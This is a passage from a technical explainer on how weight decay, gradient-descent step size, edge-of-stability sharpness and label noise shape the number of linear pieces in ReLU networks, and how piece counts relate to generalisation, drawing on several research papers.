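The fit with the smallest weight-decay penalty has three kinks. It is the same as joining the data points with straight lines, except that the two middle kinks are merged into one at x = 0, where a given change in slope adds least to the penalty. The two-kink fit instead merges each outer kink with its inner neighbour, so its slope changes only at x = −2 and x = 2.

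The gap between the fewest possible kinks and the number in the lowest-penalty fit widens when more neighbouring examples bend the same way. Boursier and Flammarion generated random data sets in which 35 neighbouring examples do so. Seventeen kinks are enough to fit such data, but the lowest-penalty fit rarely had the fewest kinks, and its number of kinks seemed able to come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 34. So even with penalised biases, weight decay can favour nearly as many kinks as there are examples, though it still prevents the number from growing with the width of the network.

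### Penalties with an exponent below one

A different penalty does favour few kinks, whatever the data. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) replaces the squared weights with the sum of |vⱼwⱼ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1. A kink of size 2 then adds 2ᵖ to the penalty, which is less than the 2 added by two kinks of size 1. With p = ½, the penalty in the four-point example is 1.41 for the single kink, 2 for joining the dots and 4.47 for the ten small kinks. For the six points on the parabola, the penalty is 5.66 for two kinks and 6.83 for three, so the sparsest fit has the lower penalty there too.

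For N examples and any p below 1, the fit with the smallest penalty provably has at most N − 2 kinks and is also among the fits with the smallest total slope change. If p is small enough, it has the fewest kinks possible, but how small p must be depends on the data. Standard weight decay corresponds to p = 1, just outside the range of the theorem. The theorem describes the lowest point of the penalised loss but doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches it. The loss has many valleys, and a very small p makes it hard for a neuron that has shrunk to nearly nothing to grow again, because the penalty rises very steeply from zero.

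### Whether training reaches the cheapest fit

Hanin calls it "plausible but by no means obvious" that gradient descent reaches a lowest-cost fit if weight decay falls to zero during training, and leaves the question open. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on ten points, using a weak penalty of λ = 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but they computed different functions, with one changing slope gradually where the other bent more sharply.

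Without weight decay, gradient flow keeps the difference δ = v² − w² − b² constant for each neuron, so the network retains the relative scale its layers had at initialization. A penalty on all three parameters makes this difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt) after a training time t. With λ = 0.001, a neuron that starts with δ = −125 reaches δ = −1 after about 2,400 units of time. The initial scale therefore matters less over time, but only if training lasts much longer than 1/λ.

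Weight decay also shrinks a neuron that is off at every training example, which the loss alone would never change. With λ = 0.001 and penalised biases, the change in slope at its kink falls by a factor of about 22,000 in 5,000 units of time. The kink stays in the same place and the slope change never reaches exactly zero, so the kink still adds a piece to an exact count, although the function is practically straight there.

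Boursier and Flammarion tested the effect of penalizing the biases, using 200 neurons, λ = 0.001 and a small set of points. When the penalty included the biases, the trained function had two visible kinks, the fewest that fit the data. When the penalty left them out, the kinks were scattered, the function was almost smooth in one place, and it had a clear extra kink at zero. These networks had no free linear term, so the difference does not depend on one. With small initial weights, both versions ended with few kinks, which agrees with the finding that neurons that start small gather in a few directions, with or without weight decay.

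### At most three kinks between neighbouring inputs

A theorem about training itself exists for very wide networks with added noise. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, study stochastic gradient descent with weight decay on all parameters, including the biases, and with a small random push to every parameter at each step. The output is the average over the neurons, not their sum. As the width grows and the step size shrinks, the neurons behave like a cloud of particles whose distribution follows a differential equation. This is the mean-field limit. After a long time, the distribution settles into a unique equilibrium, in which the density of neurons with parameters v, w and b is proportional to e^(−βE). Here 1/β is the strength of the noise, and E is the neuron's energy:

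E = v × (r₁ max(0, wx₁ + b) + r₂ max(0, wx₂ + b) + …) + (λ/2)(v² + w² + b²)

where rᵢ is the error on example i divided by the number of examples.

Consider the neurons with positive w and a kink at some point x between two neighbouring inputs. They are on only for the examples to the right of x, and b = −wx. Their energy is therefore

E = v w S(x) + (λ/2)(v² + w²(1 + x²))

where S(x) is the sum of rᵢ(xᵢ − x) over those examples. S(x) measures how much the loss would change if the network bent a little at x. There are two cases:

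- If |S(x)| is less than λ√(1 + x²), the penalty outweighs anything the bend could gain. The energy is lowest at v = w = 0, so as the noise fades, the neurons with kinks at x shrink to nothing and the function does not bend there.
- If |S(x)| is greater, the energy falls without limit as the neuron grows, and a large share of the neurons would pile up at x. The total share of all neurons is 1, so this can happen only on a set of points that becomes vanishingly small.

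Kinks can therefore survive only close to points where S(x)² reaches λ²(1 + x²). S(x) is a straight line between two neighbouring inputs, so setting these expressions equal gives a quadratic equation in x. Neurons with negative w give a second one. Shevchenko and colleagues show that the two equations together restrict kinks to at most three tiny intervals between neighbouring inputs, and that these intervals shrink to points. Three kinks are possible only if two lie exactly on the inputs and the third lies between them. With ten inputs, there can be at most 33 kinks, including those to the left and right of the data, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million.

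The same calculation explains the ties under plain weight decay. If the biases carried no penalty, the factor √(1 + x²) would be 1, and a straight line S(x) could equal λ along a whole interval. Kinks could remain anywhere in that interval, as happens between 1 and 2 in the four-point example.

The theorem requires the width to grow and the step size to shrink first, then the training time to grow, and finally the noise to fade. The known bound on the gap between a finite network and the mean-field limit grows exponentially with training time. The proof also replaces the ReLU with a smooth function that has a ceiling, and lets this function approach the ReLU. The penalty λ can be constant or fade slowly, as long as the noise fades fast enough in comparison. The theorem allows almost any random start, so its bound on the number of kinks does not require small initial weights. That bound applies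 to the function that the network approaches. A finite network with a little noise still has about as many exact kinks as neurons, though most are too faint to see.

### Kinks that the data do not require

Three kinks per gap is more than a fit needs, and the limit can have more kinks than the minimum. Shevchenko and colleagues give an example with two training points, (−10, 2) and (10, 2). The constant function 2 fits them without any kink. But a network without a free linear term has to build the constant from a neuron with w = 0 and vb = 2, which gives a penalty of 2 when the biases are included. The V-shaped function |x|/5 also fits both points, with one kink of size 0.4 at x = 0 and a penalty of only 0.4. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that for λ up to 1, the best solution cannot be straight between the two inputs. Penalising the biases therefore adds a kink here, although it removes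 kinks in the four-point example.

In their simulations, a network with 500 neurons trained on the two points approached the V shape. On another data set, the trained function was still rather smooth with a noise strength of 0.005. At 0.0001, it had sharp bends everywhere except in one place, and without noise it consisted of straight pieces. Networks with up to 5,000 neurons and different random starts gave the same overall result. In one run with 1,000 neurons, the trained function had two kinks where one would have been enough.

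Most of these runs used no weight decay, so they do not isolate its effect. The theorem requires some weight decay, so the simulations suggest that its conclusion also holds in cases the proof does not cover. They also show that having few visible kinks is not enough to indicate that weight decay produced a function. When Shevchenko and colleagues added a penalty, the network no longer fitted the data exactly and its kinks moved.

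### Several inputs

When the network has several inputs, half the smallest sum of squared weights still equals the sum of |vⱼ||wⱼ|, where |wⱼ| is now the length of the weight vector. Each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and |vⱼ||wⱼ| is the size of that bend. Ongie and Soudry (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, give the formula for general functions of d inputs. It applies the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives) to the power (d + 1)/2, integrates the result over each hyperplane, and adds up the absolute values of these integrals.

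According to Boursier and Flammarion, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that a network with the smallest weights has at most n + 1 distinct neurons for n examples. With one input, this gives at most n + 2 pieces. With two inputs and 100 examples, 101 neurons can produce up to 5,152 pieces, but fewer than 200 triangular pieces are enough to fit the same points. The limit does not grow with the width of the network, but it is far too loose to show that weight decay selects the simplest fit.

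Nakhleh and Nowak extend their result to several inputs. For every data set, there is some exponent below which minimizing their penalty gives the network with the fewest non-zero input weights and biases. Fewer non-zero weights usually mean fewer hyperplanes, but the theorem does not cover the number of pieces. For ordinary weight decay, they cite Ergen and Pilanci (2021), who prove that it gives the fewest neurons only for special data with more input dimensions than examples.

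### Deep networks

In deep networks, penalizing the sum of squared weights no longer amounts to penalizing total slope change. Ten copies of the tent map produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whose slopes are 1,024 and −1,024. Its total slope change is 2,097,152, and in a network with one hidden layer, the penalty (half the sum of squared weights) would have to be at least this large. In the deep network, each copy of the tent needs two weights of size 1, one of size 2 and one of size 4. Half the sum of their squares is 11, so the penalty for all ten copies is about 110. Another copy doubles the number of pieces and adds 11 to the penalty, while the total slope change grows fourfold. Weight decay therefore does not rule out exponentially many pieces in a deep network.

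In simpler arrangements, depth can make weight decay favour fewer kinks. Suppose a network consists of separate chains, each with one neuron per layer and L weights in a row, and each chain adds one kink to the output. If the weights of a chain multiply to c, half the sum of their squares is at least (L/2)|c|^(2/L). For L = 2, this is |c|. For L = 3, the exponent is 2/3, so the penalty behaves like that of Nakhleh and Nowak: it is 3 for two kinks of size 1 and 2.38 for one kink of size 2. In an ordinary deep network, neurons in one layer share the neurons of the previous layer as inputs, and both effects can occur at once.

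The experiments on deep networks also leave the question open. Patel and Montúfar typically saw fewer bends near the data with stronger weight decay, while Humayun and colleagues saw mixed effects. Neither group compared its trained networks with those that fit the same data using the smallest sum of squared weights.

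## How step size and noise limit bending

Weight decay limits how much a function bends by adding a penalty to the loss. Gradient descent with finite steps limits bending even without a penalty. It cannot settle at an exact fit where small changes to the weights raise the loss too steeply for the step size, and the loss rises steeply around functions that bend a lot. Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, so it has no such limit. Random noise in the gradient also reduces bending, because it keeps the network drifting from one exact fit to another, towards those that bend less.

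### When gradient descent can settle

Suppose a network has a single weight θ and its loss near a minimum is ½sθ², where s is the curvature. A gradient step of size η changes θ to (1 − ηs)θ. With s = 10 and η = 0.15, the factor 1 − ηs is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. With η = 0.25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further from the minimum. Gradient descent can stay near the minimum only if ηs is at most 2.

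With many weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another, and the distance along each of the main directions changes in the same way. The direction with the largest curvature decides whether the network stays. This largest curvature is the sharpness, so the condition is

sharpness ≤ 2/η

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021) show in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* that stochastic gradient descent must meet the same condition, because its average step equals that of gradient descent. With random batches, meeting the condition may not be enough.

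In practice, training often ends up at this limit. Cohen and colleagues (2020) found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, at which point the step size sets the sharpness. They call this the edge of stability.

### From sharpness to slope changes

Take a one-input network with one hidden layer and an output bias, and let the loss be half the mean squared error. At an exact fit, the curvature in any direction is the average, over the examples, of the squared rate at which the network's output changes in that direction. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so

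sharpness ≥ |average of ∇f(xᵢ)|²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to all weights and biases.

The output bias contributes exactly 1 to the right-hand side. For a neuron with positive w and a kink at x, let p be the share of examples to the right of x, a their average distance from x, and μ their average input. The average derivatives with respect to v, w and b are then pwa, pvμ and pv. The neuron contributes the sum of their squares, and since A² + B² is at least 2AB,

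p²w²a² + p²v²(1 + μ²) ≥ 2|v||w| × p²a√(1 + μ²)

The last factor depends only on the data and the position of the kink. A neuron that is on to the left of its kink has the same factor, computed from the examples on the left. Let g(x) be the smaller of the two factors, and zero beyond the outermost examples. Since |v||w| is the size of the slope change, adding up the neurons gives

sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

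Together with the stability condition, this is the theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The bound holds for any width and any initial weights. It also implies that gradient descent with a step size above 2 cannot settle at any exact fit, because the sharpness is always at least 1.

### What the weight allows

The weight g is largest near the middle of the data and fades towards the edges. A neuron whose kink lies near the right-hand edge can be on for only a few examples, so changing its weights affects few predictions and adds little to the sharpness. For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1,

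g(x) = ((1 − |x|)/2)³ × √(1 + ((1 + |x|)/2)²)

The table gives the largest slope change that the bound allows if the function has only one kink.

| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest slope change at η = 0.4 | Largest slope change at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 14 | 712 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 102 | 5,090 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 11,600 | 577,000 |

Larger steps therefore force the function to bend less, especially in the middle. As the step size η goes to zero, the limit 1/η − ½ grows without bound and eventually rules out no function. If a network trained with very small steps computes a simple function, the cause must be something other than step size, such as the initial weights.

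The bound also limits the total amount of bending, not the number of pieces. A thousand kinks of size 0.01 crowded around x = 0 count about as much toward the limit as a single kink of size 10 at the same place. Gradient descent may settle at any function below the limit, including one with as many kinks as the network has neurons, because the bound is not a penalty that training minimises.

To test the effect, Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network with a fixed step size, then repeated the run but tripled the step size when the network was close to its minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function. They also trained from the same starting weights with several step sizes. With the largest steps, the function was flat in the middle of the data but still bent sharply outside the range of the inputs, where g is zero. The final sharpness matched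 2/η.

The theorem assumes that no kink lies exactly on an example, but very smooth fits tend to have kinks there. A second theorem covers such fits, but it adds a term to the limit that is small only if the network has few spare neurons relative to the number of examples.

Large steps limit slopes as well as changes of slope. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) shows that at a flat minimum, the output cannot change too quickly with the input. The result extends to deep networks, but it depends on the size of the first layer's weights, which can be large.

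### Large steps and noisy targets

If the training targets are noisy, an exact fit has to bend sharply at almost every example. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses n evenly spaced inputs whose targets are pure noise of standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so the slopes between them are of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at each of the n examples, so the total change is of order σn². The paper proves that the weighted total is also of this order for every exact fit.

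Gradient descent can therefore settle at an exact fit to n examples only if the step size is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is. With ten times as many examples, the steps must be 100 times smaller. For 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1 and noise of 0.5, connecting the data points with straight lines gives a weighted total of about 18,000, so the step size would have to be below about 0.00006.

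With larger steps, the network settles at a function that does not fit the data exactly. Qiao and colleagues extend the bound to this case:

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max × (root-mean-square training error)

where all inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, and x_max is at least 1. The optimisation threshold of Boursier and Flammarion has a different cause, since much smaller steps did not make their network fit the data.

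Qiao and colleagues also bound the mean squared difference between the trained network and the true function. With n examples, this error falls like n^(−4/5), apart from logarithmic factors, in the interior of the data, where g is not too small. For evenly distributed inputs, the interior can be the middle two thirds of the range. No method has a better worst-case rate for functions with a limited total slope change, and methods in the kernel regime can do no better than n^(−2/3). At these rates, ten times as many examples reduce the first error about 6.3-fold and the second about 4.6-fold.

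The proof covers any stable solution that fits the training data at least as well as the true function, but it does not show that gradient descent finds one. If the steps are too large, the limit on bending also excludes the true function.

Their experiments come closest to showing how the number of pieces depends on step size. They trained 100 neurons on 30 noisy points from a tent-shaped function, with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, noise of 0.5, and step sizes from 0.4 down to 0.01. With larger steps, the trained function had fewer kinks within the data, and with small steps it began to fit the noise.

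With large steps, most of the kinks moved out of the range of the data, one to below −800, but they remained in the network. Many neurons also became identical over the data while still differing elsewhere. The trained network can therefore have few pieces between −0.5 and 0.5 but close to 101 over the whole line. The result depends on having one input, because on a line kinks have only two edges to move to.

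### Several inputs

Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the bound to networks with many inputs and one hidden layer. At an exact fit,

|v₁||w₁| g₁ + … + |vₘ||wₘ| gₘ ≤ 1/η − ½

Here gⱼ follows the same formula as before, based on how the hyperplane of neuron j divides the data, with distances measured perpendicular to the hyperplane. The weight again shrinks as the hyperplane moves away from the middle of the data, so large steps tend to push hyperplanes outwards. When Nacson and colleagues trained 40 neurons on 100 random points with 20 inputs each, the hidden biases were larger when the step size was larger.

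They also trained networks of 200 neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using 512 MNIST images in batches of 16 and the squared loss. Each run continued until the loss stayed below 10⁻⁸ for 2,000 epochs. Networks trained with larger steps reached flatter minima, had functions that bent less by the weighted measure, and classified new images more accurately. The bound was close to the measured sharpness.

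The limit can also exclude functions with very few pieces. Nacson and colleagues study the pyramid

max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|)

where d is the number of inputs. With two inputs, it has only five pieces: four triangular faces and the flat surroundings. A neuron in a single hidden layer, however, bends the function along an entire line, whereas the edges of the pyramid stop at its corners and its top. Further neurons have to cancel the unwanted bends, and the weighted total grows without limit as the approximation improves. No fixed step size therefore allows a network with one hidden layer to settle arbitrarily close to the pyramid.

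With two hidden layers, a small network computes the same function exactly. The first layer builds each |xᵢ| from two neurons, and the second applies the outer ReLU. Nacson and colleagues show in an experiment that gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size can converge to this network. The restriction on one hidden layer does not apply to every function, though. They also prove that when the number of inputs is odd, one-hidden-layer networks trained with a fixed step size can approximate any sufficiently smooth function that fits the data.

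### Neural shattering

With many inputs, the weight shrinks so quickly towards the edge of the data that large steps lose most of their effect. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) calculates the weight for data points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1. For a hyperplane at distance t from the centre, the weight near the edge shrinks like (1 − t)^(d+2), where d is the number of inputs. Halfway to the edge, this factor is 1/8 for one input and 1/4,096 for ten.

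A ball with many dimensions also has most of its volume near its surface. With ten inputs, about 65% of the examples lie more than 0.9 from the centre. This outer region has room for many separate caps, each cut off by one hyperplane. A neuron that is on only inside its cap can have large weights without adding much to the sharpness. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the neurons split the data into small groups.

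They saw this when they trained 2,048 neurons with a step size of 0.9 on 512 examples of a linear function with ten inputs and noise of variance 1. After training, each neuron was on for at most about 10% of the examples, and its weights remained large. At the training inputs, the network's mean squared difference from the true function was 1.105, close to the noise variance, so the network had memorised the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the difference was only 0.055.

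In theory, too, weight decay does better. Liang and colleagues study the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its training error. They prove that for stable solutions the gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) but, in the worst case, no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). For networks with small weights, a known bound is n^(−1/4) for any number of inputs. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the gap at each rate with ten inputs.

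| Rate | Factor by which the data must grow |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed for stable solutions | about 4 million |
| Fastest possible for stable solutions in the worst case | about 45 |
| Guaranteed for small weights | 16 |

Even with one input, including the edges of the data weakens the error guarantee. Over the whole range of the data, the mean squared error of stable solutions cannot fall faster than n^(−1/2) in the worst case, whereas Qiao and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−4/5) for the interior.

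The results cover networks with one hidden layer trained with plain gradient descent. Liang and colleagues leave deeper networks and methods such as Adam to future work, so the theory does not apply directly to the experiments of Humayun and colleagues.

### Data that large steps cannot protect

The shape of the data decides how easily neurons can isolate examples. If all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a hyperplane can cut off any single example. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use this to build a network with at most n neurons that fits n examples exactly, whatever their targets. Its sharpness is at most

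1 + (D² + 2)/n

where D is the largest target in absolute value. With 1,000 examples and targets between −1 and 1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, so the fit is stable at step sizes up to about 1.99. Each neuron can cut off a thin cap around its own example, so the function can have 1,001 pieces inside the sphere. Even very large steps therefore do not exclude a function with one piece for every example, though the theorem does not prove that training reaches it.

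Networks generalise better when the data lie on a few low-dimensional surfaces. If the data fill m-dimensional balls, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples, even if the network has many more than m inputs. In one experiment, the same kind of network, with 50 inputs, was trained on two data sets with noise of variance 1. On points from a sphere, it quickly memorised the noise, with a mean squared difference of 1.02 from the true function, and most neurons were on for less than 10% of the examples. On points from 20 straight lines, the difference was only 0.07, and many neurons were on for 10–40% of the examples.

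Real images fall between these extremes. When the same function generated the targets for 30,000 examples, a network trained on random Gaussian inputs soon fitted them exactly, but one trained on MNIST images did not do so for tens of thousands of steps. The errors on MNIST were larger for images that a hyperplane can separate from most of the others.

Liang and colleagues ask whether batch normalisation speeds up training by making each layer's inputs easier to split into small groups. This would fit with Humayun and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation raises the number of boundaries near the data, but nobody has tested the connection in these experiments.

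### Training past the edge

The stability argument applies only if the network can settle at a minimum. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing once the network classifies every example correctly, so it never settles at one. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* studies gradient descent in this case for a very small network, with large steps that often push the sharpness above 2/η.

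The data are the points −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, −1 and 1, and the network is

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + c

Its kinks lie at b/w and −b/w. Every network that classifies the three points correctly has |w| greater than |b|, so both kinks lie between the outer points. If training stays in this region, the kinks converge to 0 for any constant step size, and the function approaches a V shape that crosses zero at −½ and ½. The V has two pieces, the fewest possible for two label changes. The loss is about 5/(ηt) after t steps. Because b can keep changing sign, the kinks need not coincide at any finite time.

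Very large steps can even help. Starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1 with a step size of 256, the loss rises from about 1.94 to about 96 after the first step, then falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ after the second. The kinks are then at about −0.17 and 0.17, closer together than at the start.

But large steps can also make training fail. If b falls below −|w|, both neurons are off for all three points, so the gradients of w and b vanish and the loss can't fall below ln(27/4), about 1.91. The function is then constant over the data, so it has one piece only because training has failed. Similar failures occurred when the researchers trained 16 neurons to distinguish the digits 3 and 5 in MNIST images. The network fitted the data in 23 of 30 runs, and all the neurons ended up off in the other seven. In the successful runs, neurons kept switching on and off for some images late in training, so the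 pieces near the data had not become fixed.

### Noise in the labels

Even with small steps, noise can make a function simpler. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss, with fresh random noise added to the target at every step. Without this noise, training would stop at the first exact fit it reached, because every gradient there is zero. The noise keeps moving the weights randomly while the loss pulls them back, as in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is a random walk with such a pull. The average loss during this motion is higher where the loss curves upwards more steeply, so the weights slowly drift towards flatter exact fits.

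Blanc and colleagues prove that a network can stay at an exact fit only if it is a local minimum, among the exact fits, of

R = average over the examples of |∇f(xᵢ)|²

R is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, up to a constant factor, whereas the step size limits only the largest curvature. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) starts from a different mathematical model and also concludes that the effect of label noise in general networks is proportional to R.

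For a one-input ReLU network, R is again a cost on weighted slope changes. Applying the earlier inequality to each neuron gives a cost of at least

2|v||w| × p × √(s(1 + q))

where p is the share of examples for which the neuron is on, s is their average squared distance from the kink, and q is their average squared input. Between two neighbouring inputs, p and q are constant and √s curves upwards as the kink moves. As with weight decay on the biases, this favours merging kinks. At a local minimum, neurons that are on for the same two or more examples, with output weights of the same sign and kinks strictly between the same two inputs, must therefore share one kink.

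Blanc and colleagues prove that if the function switches between bending upwards and downwards more often than the data require, some tiny change to the weights lowers R and keeps the fit exact. This doesn't directly limit the number of kinks. For points on a parabola, it only requires the function to bend upwards throughout, with few kinks or many. The theorem treats the slope of the ReLU at its kink as zero and adds a free linear term to the network. The general result on R assumes smooth networks, so it applies to ReLU networks only by analogy.

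Blanc and colleagues trained networks on 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts gave five clearly different functions, all fitting the points exactly. With noise, ten starts gave simple functions close to straight lines between neighbouring points. In another run, the length of the function's graph fell from about 5.2 to 4.3 when they added noise. They did not count the functions' linear pieces.

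The loss falls to nearly zero first, and this simplification then takes much longer. In a related matrix problem, the time it took was inversely proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step size would make it four times as long. The effect disappears if only the output weights change, because the network's output is then linear in those weights and ∇f and R stay constant. The effect should therefore be weak in the kernel regime, where training fits the data mainly by changing the output weights.

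### Noise from batches

The noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent comes from its random batches, and it vanishes at an exact fit because every example has zero error. Blanc and colleagues point out that adding label noise is equivalent to including each example twice, once with its target slightly too high and once slightly too low. No function can fit both copies, so the noise continues. They suggest, but do not prove, that large data sets that are hard to fit may have the same effect without added noise.

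The bounds on weighted slope change do not include batch size, and Nacson and colleagues consider its effect secondary to step size. Batch noise did not seem to drive the migration of pieces that Humayun and colleagues observed. Neither result gives the number of pieces at different batch sizes, but researchers have measured it together with accuracy on new data.

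## Whether fewer pieces mean better predictions

For functions of one input, a counting argument links having fewer linear pieces to better predictions on new data, but only when the number of pieces is small compared with the number of training examples. In experiments on image classifiers, accuracy is more closely related to how much the function bends and how often its predicted label changes than to its number of linear pieces.

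### The counting argument

A continuous one-input function with k pieces has 2k free numbers: the positions of its k − 1 kinks, its k slopes and its height at one point. If a computer stores each number with B bits, there are at most 2^(2kB) such functions. Suppose we use them to classify inputs, and call a function bad if it misclassifies more than a share ε of new inputs. A bad function classifies n independent training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that at least one bad function fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^(2kB) e^(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

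ε = (2kB ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For example, with 10 pieces, 16 bits per number, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, any function of this kind that fits the training data misclassifies at most about 2.2% of new inputs. With 1,000 pieces, the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The argument depends only on k and n, not on how training found the function. The error bound of Safran and colleagues for data with r label changes uses a version of the argument that does not count bits. It relies on the fact that functions with k pieces can produce every labelling of k + 1 points, but none can produce alternating labels on k + 2 points.

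### Far below the maximum can still be too many

A network with ten layers of 100 neurons can have up to 101¹⁰ pieces along a line, or about 10²⁰. Hanin and Rolnick found that with random weights it typically has about 1,000, or one per neuron. This lower count does not prevent the network from memorising 500 examples, because 499 straight segments are enough to fit any targets on them.

A high piece count does not prove that a network will predict badly either. Composing ten copies of the tent map produces 1,024 pieces from fewer than 120 weights and biases. For 10,000 examples, the formula gives an error of at most about 13% when applied to the number of weights and biases, but it gives no guarantee when applied to 2,048 free numbers, two for each piece.

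With several inputs, the number of pieces is an even worse guide to the number of free parameters. One layer of 96 neurons with two inputs can divide the plane into 4,657 pieces, but it has only 384 weights and hidden biases. The pieces cannot vary independently, because each neuron bends the function along a whole line and affects every piece bordering that line.

In 2017, Serra and colleagues raised the concern that a network might generalise badly if it had enough regions for each training point to have its own. Their early evidence was more favourable. Accuracy was related to the number of regions when no layer was too narrow, and they suggested using this number to compare similar networks.

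### More pieces and lower error in wide networks

In later measurements on larger networks, the number of pieces did not track accuracy. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, counted pieces along 1,024 closed paths through the input space. Each path started at a training image and passed through copies of it shifted by a few pixels, so it stayed near realistic images. They compared the number of pieces with a measure of bending, the absolute deviation. For each straight part of a path, this is the area between the network's output and the straight line joining its values at the two ends. One sharp bend can therefore give a larger deviation than a thousand pieces with almost the same slope.

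The main experiment used residual networks (ResNet18) of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. As the width grew, the test error fell, then rose until the networks could just fit every training label, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The number of pieces rose steadily with width, while the absolute deviation peaked where the test error did and then declined with it. The widest networks thus had the most pieces but predicted better than narrower ones that could only just fit the data.

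The number of pieces also changed inconsistently when the task became harder. With 20% wrong labels, the ResNet18 had more pieces than with clean labels on 95% of the paths, but VGG8, a convolutional network with eight layers, had fewer on practically every path. The absolute deviation was higher with wrong labels on practically every path in both networks. Across all the training settings, networks with the same density of pieces had very different test errors.

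*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) offers an explanation for double descent that fits the counting argument. In its explanation, error falls a second time because larger models can be more compressible while fitting the data about equally well. A function that takes fewer bits to describe has a better generalization guarantee, however many weights or pieces the network has.

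### Regions with the same label

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, count regions along the straight segment between two random training images. A region is a connected stretch on which the network predicts the same label, so a prediction that changes from cat to dog and back to cat gives three regions. They check the prediction at 200 points on each segment and average the counts over 100 segments. One region can contain any number of linear pieces, because the network can bend without changing the predicted label.

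In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained three image networks (ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18) on CIFAR-10. They trained each with 27 combinations of learning rate (0.1, 0.01 or 0.001), batch size (256, 512 or 1,024) and weight decay (10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷). The correlation between the number of regions and the generalisation gap was 0.98 within each network and 0.93 across all three, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Common measures based on the size of the weights or the margin correlated poorly with the gap in ResNet18.

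Across nine networks, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet. They stayed high when Li and colleagues counted regions in spaces of two to five dimensions, drew the segments from test images, or replaced stochastic gradient descent with Adam or Adagrad.

Larger learning rates and smaller batches gave fewer regions and smaller gaps. The learning-rate result agrees with the finding that large steps limit bending. Humayun and colleagues found that larger batches made bends migrate sooner, which does not contradict the batch-size result because the two groups measured different things at different times.

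### The theorem about learning rates

Li and colleagues also prove a limit for networks with one hidden layer, no biases, and output weights fixed at 1 or −1, trained with the squared loss on N examples. The proof assumes that every input has length at least r and that training has reached the edge of stability, where the sharpness is about 2/η for learning rate η.

Along the segment between two training inputs, each neuron switches at most once, and a neuron that switches is on at exactly one end. The label cannot change and change back without a switch in between. The number of regions is therefore at most the number of neurons that are on at one end, plus the number that are on at the other, plus 2. Each neuron that is on for an example also makes the loss curve more steeply, so the sharpness limits how many neurons can be on. Together, these facts give

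average number of regions ≤ (2N/r²) × sharpness + 2

which is of order N/(r²η). A learning rate ten times as large thus lowers the limit about tenfold.

The same proof limits the number of linear pieces along the segment, since every kink there also requires a neuron that switches on or off. The bounds on weighted slope change do not limit the number of pieces, because they allow any number of faint kinks. This proof limits even faint kinks because the output weights are fixed, so a neuron adds as much to the sharpness when its input weights are tiny as when they are large.

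The limit is loose for realistic data. With 50,000 examples, inputs of length 30 and a learning rate of 0.1, it is about 2,200 regions. The deep networks in the experiments, which the theorem does not cover, averaged between 2 and 20 regions. The limit also grows with the number of examples. Li and colleagues note that this is unavoidable in the worst case, when the examples are points on a line with alternating labels.

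The theorem links the learning rate to the number of regions, but the evidence linking regions to accuracy is experimental. A 2024 abstract of *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* also mentioned a theoretical connection to a generalisation bound, but the 2025 abstract does not.

### What a correlation across training settings can establish

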